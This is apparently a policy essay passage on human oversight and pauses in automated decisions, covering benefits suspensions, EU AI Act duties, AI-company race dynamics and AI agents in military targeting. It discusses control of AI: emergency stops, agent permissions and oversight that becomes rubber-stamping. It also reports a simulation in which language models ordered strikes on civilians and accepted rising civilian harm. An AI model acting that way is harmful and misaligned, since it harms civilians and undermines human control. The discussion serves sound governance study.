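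Bank supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can eventually freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw a licence. A bank takes the warning seriously only if it believes an order could follow. The benefits board might similarly ask for an explanation first, then require caseworkers to recheck a sample, then cut the number of flags, and finally suspend the match.

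For AI companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the stop to a short published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with the power to stop these actions would not report to the chief executive. One person can act faster than a committee but can also be wrong, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal.

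The proposal describes the independent body as five to seven people who read companies' written answers about who holds control. The body is described as not a regulator and as having no power to stop anything, but it would also be at the top of the supervisor's escalation chain and decide whether an emergency stop continues. Those decisions require technical staff and access to evidence, which the plan for the body does not provide.

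Every deadline also needs a rule for what happens if no one responds, and the right rule depends on who asked for what. Suppose the agency wants to change its matching rules and the board has 30 days to respond. If silence counted as approval, a government could get any change through by leaving the board short of staff. Counting silence as refusal would give the government a reason to fund the board, because a staff shortage would block its own plans. A change that got first payments to families sooner would need a different rule. An emergency stop should lapse unless the board confirms it, since one person imposed it quickly and perhaps on weak evidence.

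In a democracy, a minister will probably be able to overrule the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing every override, along with who made it and why. They point to Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that gives a public opinion on whether a bill is legally sound. The council can't block the bill, but a government that ignores its opinion has to do so openly. This publicity restrains ministers most when overrides are rare enough to make the news.

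The person who says no also needs protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting the supervisor, but not the public, see who challenged a decision, and choosing challengers whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. Reviewers also need to know that nobody will punish them for a stop that proves unnecessary if they had good grounds for it at the time.

### A name on every decision

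People can object to a decision more easily when someone has to take responsibility for it. Nobody was responsible for HMRC's scheme, so a worried caseworker would not have known whom to persuade.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of each important decision before anyone acts on it. It would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone would later add the outcome. The public would see a summary, including the name of anyone who had overridden a warning.

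The record has to cover early decisions as well as the final one. At HMRC, the important entry would have been the workshop's decision to drop the payroll check. Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply the same idea to AI agents, which can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

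Naming people could produce the scapegoats that Green warns about, so the person named has to be senior enough to have had a real choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also judge the decision by what the person knew and how they answered objections, whatever the outcome. Otherwise, a benefits official who feared blame for every wrongful suspension might never suspend anyone, just as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Even with these safeguards, naming someone achieves little if the record cannot lead to consequences such as a correction, compensation or a sanction.

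### Four working models

Several institutions already let someone interrupt an action, but they differ in what happens while that person is thinking.

| Model | Trigger | What is held | Time limit | Default on silence | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | Signs of weakness, or a request for permission | A particular step, such as a dividend or takeover | Varies; usually 60 working days to oppose the purchase of a large stake in an EU bank | The purchase may go ahead | A court or tribunal, on appeal |
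| Data monitoring committee in a clinical trial | A scheduled look at the results, or a safety alarm | Usually nothing, as the trial continues | Meeting dates fixed in advance | The trial continues | The trial's sponsor, because the committee only advises |
| UK "double lock" on surveillance warrants | A minister's decision to issue a warrant | The warrant, except in urgent cases | None normally; three working days in urgent cases | An ordinary warrant never starts; an urgent one expires after five working days | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, if the minister asks for a second decision |
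| Toyota's andon cord | A worker notices a fault | A section of the assembly line | The rest of the work cycle, often under a minute | The line stops | A team leader who has dealt with the fault |

The double lock comes closest to a deliberative pause. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve a minister's decision to issue a surveillance warrant before it takes effect. Both Houses of Parliament normally have to agree before anyone can remove a commissioner. In an urgent case, surveillance starts immediately and the commissioner reviews it afterwards. If the commissioner refuses approval, the surveillance must stop and the commissioner can order the collected material destroyed. This corrects a mistake quickly, but officials still know what they have already heard. Even in ordinary cases, the target doesn't know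 about the warrant and so can't point out a mistake.

Data monitoring committees complicate the view that a power to recommend is not control. Their members are independent experts who see a trial's results while the doctors and patients still don't know who is receiving which treatment. They can only advise, but sponsors usually follow their advice. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial almost immediately. Ofqual's advisers had no formal power either, but a monitoring committee's advice is probably more effective because others can enforce it. A drug company that ignored it would have to explain itself to regulators, ethics committees and perhaps courts, any of which could make it stop.

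Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the andon cord as a way for any worker to stop the whole factory. In Toyota's usual arrangement, though, pulling the cord first calls a team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. If the team leader hasn't cleared the problem by then, that section stops. A worker who is unsure can therefore raise the alarm with little disruption, and a team leader can't keep the line running by ignoring it. The benefits agency could copy this by letting any caseworker report a suspected fault in the data match, and automatically stopping new suspensions if nobody responds within a day.

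### Capture, disuse and paperwork

Supervisors can come to serve the organisation they supervise. Enron, an American energy company, paid the accountants Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen approved its books, and both firms collapsed. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. Separate funding addresses Andersen's problem but only part of Boeing's, which also involved expertise. The people who understand an aircraft or an AI model best have often worked for its maker, or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor and a company, but accept that some dependence will remain. The EDPS cites the scholar Johann Laux's proposal to rotate overseers or limit their terms. This makes it harder for an organisation to win them over, but the board loses people just as they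 have learned where the agency's problems are.

Other supervisors stay independent but do not use all their powers. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. By its own count, it inspected the bank 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that required action. It used many of its powers but never the most drastic. In March 2023 the bank collapsed, and within a weekend its rival UBS agreed to take it over. FINMA afterwards asked for stronger powers, including the power to impose fines.

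FINMA's reluctance is understandable, because closing a bank of that size could have started the panic it was trying to prevent. A stop that does so much damage is hard to use, so the middle steps of the ladder matter more. American law tries to overcome such reluctance with a trigger. When a bank's capital falls to a critical level, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or document why another action would be better. This might not have helped in Switzerland, since FINMA and the central bank said four days before the takeover that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have the supervisor record its decisions not to act, and have someone review them. At the benefits agency, that record would be a dated note explaining why the board let the match continue after seeing a rise in wrongful suspensions.

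Some oversight procedures never affect a decision. A company can set triggers that nothing ever meets, or record objections only when it is too late to act on them. The number of stops is a poor measure of oversight, because many stops may mean vigilant supervision or careless work beforehand, and none may mean good work or a supervisor nobody listens to. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A manager could inflate that figure by proposing something extreme and then giving way. The benefits board would learn more by turning off the match for a day without warning and checking whether any suspensions still went out.

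### Who oversees the overseer

If caseworkers need a board to protect them, the board presumably needs someone to watch it, and that watcher needs another, without end. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is no last checker, "only the next one". They ask the independent body to publish its funding, decisions and mistakes, and to dissolve if no company or investor takes part within two years.

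The board can be overseen without an endless chain of higher bodies. An auditor can check its records, a court can hear an appeal against a stop, and a legislature can question its members and eventually replace them. None of these bodies is above all the others, and each sees something different. Laux's proposals include a narrow remit for each overseer and the right of affected people to go to court, so they can start a check even when every official is satisfied.

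The board's unnecessary stops would be easier to notice than its failures to stop a bad match. If it stopped the match unnecessarily, the agency would complain the same day and could show how much money it was losing, whereas a bad match that continued would harm thousands of separate families who might not know the board existed. Someone outside the board therefore needs to look for missed stops, for example by investigating a random sample of suspensions each year and comparing the results with what the board knew.

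It also helps to let the board block decisions but not make them. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an act of government but did not govern. If the agency captured the benefits board, the board might fail to protect a family, but it couldn't cut off the family's money itself. An overcautious board could leave the state paying claims it doesn't owe, but a minister can see that cost and can end it by publishing a reason.

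Each additional layer of oversight takes people away from reviewing files. At 20 minutes a file, a caseworker with 120 hours a month can review 360 suspensions. Before the agency hires someone to supervise the board's supervisor, it should ask whether that person would find more mistakes by reviewing those 360 files.

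## What the law requires, and what it says about time

An agency can take away the time and authority it gives its reviewers unless a law forbids it. Several laws now require human involvement in automated decisions. Most let the agency choose how long a reviewer gets with each case, and many let the decision take effect before anyone has looked at it. Older rules about hearings and appeals, which courts and legislatures made with human officials in mind, often do more to delay a decision.

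### A right to a person, before or after

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

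According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024), a person has to review the case before the final decision if none of these exceptions applies. If one does, the review can come afterwards, when the affected person asks for it.

Suppose the invented benefits agency is in an EU country. It has no contract with its claimants, and consent from people who need the money would hardly be freely given, so it would need a statute authorising it to suspend payments automatically. With that statute, it could stop payments first and provide human review later. The GDPR gives an organisation a month to respond to a request under Article 22, and up to two more if the request is complex. Article 22 doesn't require the agency to keep paying in the meantime.

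Article 18 comes closer to a hold, because someone who disputes the accuracy of data about them can require an organisation to restrict use of the data while it checks. A claimant who booked a flight but never boarded could try this if a record showed that she had left the country. It would be less useful to a family who flew out and came home by road, because the record of their outbound flight was correct. The agency might also invoke the exception for important public interests, and restricting use of the data would not necessarily reverse a suspension already in force.

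### When the score is the decision

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her credit score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

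The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

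The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises automated decisions must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result. The judgment does not require any of these steps to happen before the decision takes effect.

For the benefits agency, the judgment suggests that a court should look at what caseworkers do with a flag as well as who signs the suspension. Poland's job centres, where clerks overruled the software in under 1% of cases, would be an obvious place to look. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate organisations, which is partly why the Court feared that the law would leave a gap. A court might treat a caseworker inside the agency differently.

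Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities partly fill this gap. Levitina reports that, under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and that reviewers should consider information beyond the machine's output. A caseworker who sees only the flag would fail this test, but one who also has the payroll record open for 90 seconds might pass.

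Levitina also identifies a perverse incentive. An organisation that adds a human to the process can claim that Article 22 no longer applies, and that it therefore need not tell people about the automation. A claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her can't ask whether the caseworker really checked.

### The AI Act's duties, and their new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler then investigates. This is because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension whatever the investigation finds. A company can't avoid the classification by adding a person to the process.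 Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does a minor task, such as translating an application.

That reading is sensible because it doesn't reward rubber-stamping. However, the European Commission also points out that not every automated decision system counts as AI under the Act. A program that compares two addresses by a fixed rule may fall outside it, even though a mistaken match would harm a family just as much.

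The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). As of early December, the guidelines still appear to be a draft. Even the final version will not bind the courts.

Article 14 of the Act covers the design of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the July 2026 amendments, requires developers to let the people who oversee a system understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a factory robot, a safe state is usually easy to identify. For the data match, it could mean that all suspended payments resume, or only that the software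 produces no new suspensions, which would not help families whose payments have already been suspended.

Developers also have to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak protection. In a European Commission experiment with recruiters and lenders, warning participants that the AI might lead them to discriminate did not make them follow it less.

One paragraph of Article 14 does require a decision to wait. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The match triggers a deliberative pause that lasts until both people confirm, and the organisation may not act if either fails to respond. The Act sets no minimum time, so two hurried officers could confirm a match within a minute. It also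 lets EU or national law remove the requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to detention or deportation.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time, but the article does not mention time. It also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so a manager who halves the minutes per file could argue that he is using that freedom.

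Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of the whole system if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay. A duty like this might have made HMRC stop sooner in October 2025.

The Act does set a deadline in hours for one kind of police search. Officers who use AI to look for a suspect in recorded footage must request authorisation either beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. The search can begin before anyone has considered the request, but if the authority refuses, officers must stop immediately and delete the data.

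None of these duties yet protects a benefits claimant. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect that July, postponed them. It blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as benefits, credit and recruitment
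- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices

Some claimants may wait longer, since public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply. The July amendment also softened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge.

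### Britain, Canada and California

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with new rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. All of these safeguards can come after the decision has taken effect.

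The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making because staff carried out a manual step before each suspension. Under the new wording, HMRC would have to show that the step was meaningful. If it couldn't, claimants would gain the right to a human review, but their payments could still stop before the review took place. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could in principle exclude a ten-second review.

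Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, links human involvement to the seriousness of the decision. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At Level I the effects are reversible and brief, at Level II reversible and short-term, at Level III difficult to reverse, and at Level IV irreversible. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the system can decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II.

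This follows the economists' reasoning about irreversible choices, and it puts reviewers where mistakes are hardest to undo. But a benefits suspension that the agency can lift next month looks like Level II, so the Directive might not require anyone to read the file first. The suspension can be reversed, but an eviction that results from it may not be. The scoring also deducts points if a department has taken enough precautions, such as consulting experts. A system just above the boundary could therefore drop to Level II and no longer require a human decision.

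California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology contain one of the more exact definitions of human involvement. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business whose technology replaces this kind of involvement must generally let people opt out, which can put a person in charge before the decision is made. In many cases the business can instead offer an appeal to a human after the decision.

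On paper, the definition would exclude a clerk who approves everything, but it sets no length of time for the analysis. The rules cover businesses making decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs, so they would not apply to a public benefits agency.

### Decisions that wait for a challenge

Administrative law has its own version of the hold. If a challenge has suspensive effect, the decision does not apply while the challenge is pending. This is the general rule in Germany, where someone who objects in time to an authority's order can usually ignore it until the authority has dealt with the objection. The authority can insist on immediate enforcement in the public interest, but it normally has to give specific written reasons.

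Legislatures often remove suspensive effect where the state's money is at stake. German law does so for taxes and for job centre decisions to withdraw or reduce basic income support. The claimant then has to ask a court to restore the payments while the case continues. In France and Britain, a challenge in court generally leaves the decision in force unless a judge orders otherwise. British claimants can appeal against the loss of a benefit, but generally not against its suspension during an enquiry.

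Human rights law requires suspensive effect in some cases. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007) that a person facing removal to a country where they risk torture must have access to a remedy that automatically halts the removal, because compensation or a later ruling would come too late.

American constitutional law has gone further on welfare payments than most data protection law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because a family that wrongly lost its last source of income might have nothing to live on while it waited for a later hearing. The Court accepted that the state would pay some people who were not entitled to benefits and might never recover the money.

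Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to require a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits, which did not depend on financial need. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. These factors roughly match the terms of the inequality for the invented agency: the harm (H), the errors (e) and the share of them that review catches (d), and the cost of review (r) and of waiting (w). The Court did not put numbers on the factors, and its decision depended heavily on how poor it assumed the recipients to be. Eldridge had argued that people in his position could face a wait of more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

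California's welfare offices apply the *Goldberg* approach. They generally have to give ten days' notice before cutting cash aid, and if the recipient asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the aid continues until the hearing is decided. A recipient who loses may have to repay it.

Automation can weaken these older protections. German authorities must usually hear people before taking away a right, but the general administrative statute lets them skip the hearing when they issue decisions with automatic equipment. German tax offices can also assess a return without any official seeing it, and an objection doesn't normally delay payment. As a safeguard, the tax code requires officials to thoroughly examine a random sample of returns as well as those the software flags. The random sample protects later taxpayers more than the one who has just received a mistaken bill.

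Online moderation works similarly. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) explains that an EU platform can remove a post automatically and involve qualified staff only when the user complains. If the post is about a demonstration the next day, the demonstration may be over before staff restore it.

### What the claimant would get

The table applies these rules to one suspension at the invented agency, as if the agency were in each place in turn.

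| Rule | When a person must examine the case | Does the money continue until then? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, without a law that authorises automated suspensions | Before the suspension | Yes |
| GDPR, with such a law | Afterwards, if the claimant asks | Only if that law says so |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | No fixed point, but overseers must be able to override the system | Not required |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Afterwards, if the claimant asks | Not required |
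| Canada, Level II | No requirement for direct involvement | Not required |
| Canada, Level III or IV | Before the final decision | Yes |
| *Goldberg v. Kelly*, for welfare based on need | At a hearing before the payments stop, if the claimant asks | Yes |
| German-style suspensive effect | After the claimant objects | Yes, from the objection, unless a statute excludes it |

In four of the eight rows, the claimant has to trigger the review. That matters a great deal for families who have moved, read the language poorly or don't open official letters. If 4% of the agency's 10,000 monthly suspensions are wrong, 400 families are wrongly suspended each month. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond. At that rate, 240 of the 400 families would never trigger a review, although people who have lost money they are owed would probably respond more often.

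A review before the suspension protects people who stay silent, but it depends on the caseworker. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for her to spend on the file. The best protection would be to continue payment while a caseworker checks the records, and then for long enough afterwards for the claimant to object.

### A person in the room

Legal scholars have warned for years that duties of human oversight may ensure only that a person is present. Koulu (2020) argues in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that lawmakers like oversight because it is easy to add to a procedure and easy to observe. Oversight can then become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

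Koulu also explains why a legislature might want a person involved. Officials use discretion to adapt a general rule to an unusual case, and people who meet a decision-maker can feel heard. Koulu discusses the legal theorist Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that the silences, pauses and other inefficiencies of court procedure may give judges room for discretion. Someone who streamlined the procedure could remove that room without realising it. This is one of the few legal arguments about oversight that directly concern time. It applies most strongly to cases that call for discretion, and much less to checking whether two addresses match.

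Levitina objects that the GDPR holds organisations responsible for providing meaningful human review but sets no standard for the quality of the human decision, and that the claimant has no influence over that quality. Levitina proposes that organisations set performance standards for their reviewers, assess the reviewers in the impact assessments that already cover the software, and tell people how much of a decision was made by a human. The benefits agency could meet this demand by publishing the average time its caseworkers spend on a file and the share of planted errors they catch.

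In *A Warm Body in the Loop*, Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 of the AI Act presumes almost superhuman abilities in a single overseer, who must monitor the system, detect its faults, interpret its output and know when to stop it. They also question the assumption that a human is better simply for being human, because that assumption may protect familiar bad practices and ignore improvements that good automation could bring. They ask what the benchmark should be, and suggest decision quality and error rates as possibilities. Legislators who adopted such a benchmark would sometimes have to accept that a reviewer makes decisions worse.

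The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias attracts similar criticism. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. For example, a developer who puts a warning on the screen cannot stop an agency from giving each caseworker 200 files and a weekly target.

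Defenders of flexible duties can reply that no single rule could suit everything the law covers. The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that evaluates benefit claims and software that prioritises emergency calls for ambulances. A five-day pause might be reasonable before suspending someone's benefits, but a five-minute delay in sending an ambulance could kill someone having a heart attack. Article 14 therefore asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Levitina accepts that procedures may vary as long as the review is meaningful. Caseworkers could also treat a fixed minimum as a target, leaving each file open for exactly ten minutes.

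This is a good argument against setting one review time in statute for every use, but not for letting organisations avoid choosing one. A law could require each deployer to state in advance how much reviewer time a case needs, what happens to the decision in the meantime, and whether it lapses or takes effect if nobody responds. The emergency service could state that its dispatch decisions take effect at once and that a supervisor checks them afterwards. The benefits agency would have to justify its figure, and an inspector could compare it with the hours its caseworkers have.

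## Pausing when rivals do not

Armies and AI companies have competitors, so their strongest practical objection to a pause is that whoever pauses loses to whoever does not. A benefits agency that delays a suspension by five days does not face this problem, because no other body pays the same benefit. The 1,386 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July accept much of the objection. They describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

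### Two companies and one table

Two imaginary AI companies, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to pause for safety checks before training their next model. The scores are also imaginary, and higher is better.

| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| **Alder continues** | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Birch continues, Alder gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever Birch does, Alder does better by continuing. The same is true of Birch, so both continue and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

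Verification can change the result. Suppose the companies agree that each will pause for as long as the other does. If one cheats, the other has a probability p of finding out in time to resume work, in which case both get 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3p on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. Inspectors don't need to catch every violation, but they do need to catch cheating early, because detection is of little use once the cheating company has won.

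Rosenbacke and colleagues point to American and Soviet missile inspections as evidence that rivals can check each other. In a 1987 treaty, the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors onto their sites. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating, and training runs inside a data centre are harder to count than missiles. The AI company Anthropic has already agreed to admit outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

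Mutual limits work by changing the scores. If a law took more than one point from any company that continued, pausing would be the better choice whatever the other company did. But a country's law applies only within its borders, and a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a contract's limits on training, like the terms of many treaties, take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that no company is bound alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

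A pause can also set a company back so little that it is worth taking alone. If Alder's pause were so short that Alder scored 1.5 when Birch continued, and Birch gained only 2.5 from continuing, both would do better to pause. But the pauses that set a company back least may also achieve the least.

The objection depends heavily on the table's score of 4 for winning the race alone. A company that races ahead and causes a disaster will probably suffer from it too. If winning alone were worth only 2, neither company would gain by breaking a joint pause, although each would still continue if it expected the other to. Reassuring each company that the other will pause would then matter more than punishing one that breaks the pause. The score of 0 for pausing alone is also open to dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices attract the best recruits,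 and that other companies copy a practice once a few candidates mention it when turning them down. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

Investors push companies not to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that in the eleven months to August 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing, much of it through multi-year commitments. A company with commitments that large loses money whenever a pause delays a product, even if no rival overtakes it.

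### How AI shortens targeting decisions

Military planners valued speed long before AI. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, traces much of the current thinking to John Boyd, an American strategist whose theory of air combat drew on the Korean War. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. American doctrine, building on Boyd, holds that success often depends on completing this cycle faster and more accurately than the enemy.

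AI can shorten each step. Some systems gather and display sensor data, which helps commanders observe and orient themselves. Others influence the decision by suggesting what to do. Thunderforge, an American project, is meant to draft operational plans and test them in simulated battles. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), the main limit on speed is now the work of combining drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from people on the ground. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

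Meaningful human deliberation about a strike has to cover what the law of armed conflict asks of an attacker. Someone has to establish that the target is military, and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They also have to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. That requires evidence, time to consider what else the evidence could mean, and authority to refuse. (Meaningful human control is a broader idea, and people can partly satisfy it by designing a system well.)

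In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the report is right, the officers approved strikes without deliberating, since nobody can find out in 20 seconds whether a man is a fighter or who else is in his house.

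### Approving what an agent has chosen

Davidovic argues that reviewing the final recommendation for longer would not be enough if an AI agent had prepared it. For example, a commander might say that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask which one. An agent built on a large language model could plan for itself how to find the answer. It would choose which drones to redirect and decide whether a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38 came from the same truck. It would also draw on its memory of earlier missions and judge when it had enough evidence to report back. The commander could accept or reject the answer, but only after the agent had made most of the choices that produced it.

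Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. A signature alone doesn't meet this standard. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who receives evidence against a suspect from a police officer, but not the video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor writes the charge, but anyone asking why an innocent man ended up in court would look first at the officer's omission.

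The comparison is persuasive, although commanders have always relied on staff who select what they see. A commander can question a human analyst about what he discarded and hold him responsible for it. She might do some of this with an agent too, if it were required to keep the evidence it rejected and she had time to look. Davidovic's argument is strongest where there is too much data for her to check. The argument is also partly about the future, since there is no public evidence that Lattice, the commercial battle-management system Davidovic uses as an example, relies on language-model agents. But the US defence department plans, in its AI strategy of January 2026, to use agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

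A ten-minute pause would give the commander little to deliberate about if she had only the agent's summary. She would do better with a second analyst who had the original drone footage and had not seen the agent's answer.

### When defence cannot wait

Those who take the opposing view point to attacks that leave no time to pause for review. A missile that skims the sea at about the speed of sound may come over a ship's horizon some 25 kilometres away, which leaves the crew about 75 seconds. Many warships therefore carry guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Supporters of such weapons argue that people exercise judgement earlier, when they test the gun, decide what it may fire at and choose when to switch it on.

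Judgements made before deployment can be wrong, and the crew may have no time to correct them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile of the kind that attacks radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry listed the software's very broad criteria for such missiles among the causes. Those criteria should have been questioned before the war.

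Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but argues that the human judgement supplied during development and testing is not enough. An agent divides its orders into smaller goals, reorders them as the situation changes and learns from what it remembers. After it has done this enough, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain why it recommended a particular target. Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise such an agent as it works, because only another AI could keep up with it.

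Drinkall's experiment gives some support to this reply. Drinkall put three language models in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90, so testing before deployment can at least identify the worse model. But the models accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. On Drinkall's scale, average expected harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, and a test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed the increase. All three models are now old, and none had special training for military use.

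The two views conflict less than they seem to. The ship's gun has a narrow task, its designers can list nearly everything it should fire at, and waiting would defeat its purpose. An agent that searches a city for targets has a much broader task, and the people it selects are often not about to attack anyone. An army can't justify using the agent by citing the gun's need for speed. It should have to show how many minutes it would lose by waiting and what the enemy could do in that time.

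Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic, and that governments should stop relying on a human signature as a main safeguard where it has no real effect. They should put more effort into testing and into limits written in ordinary code that no language model interprets.

### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. In that time, satellites must detect the launch and officers must assess it and reach the president, who might then have ten minutes or less to respond before the first warheads landed. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

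On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

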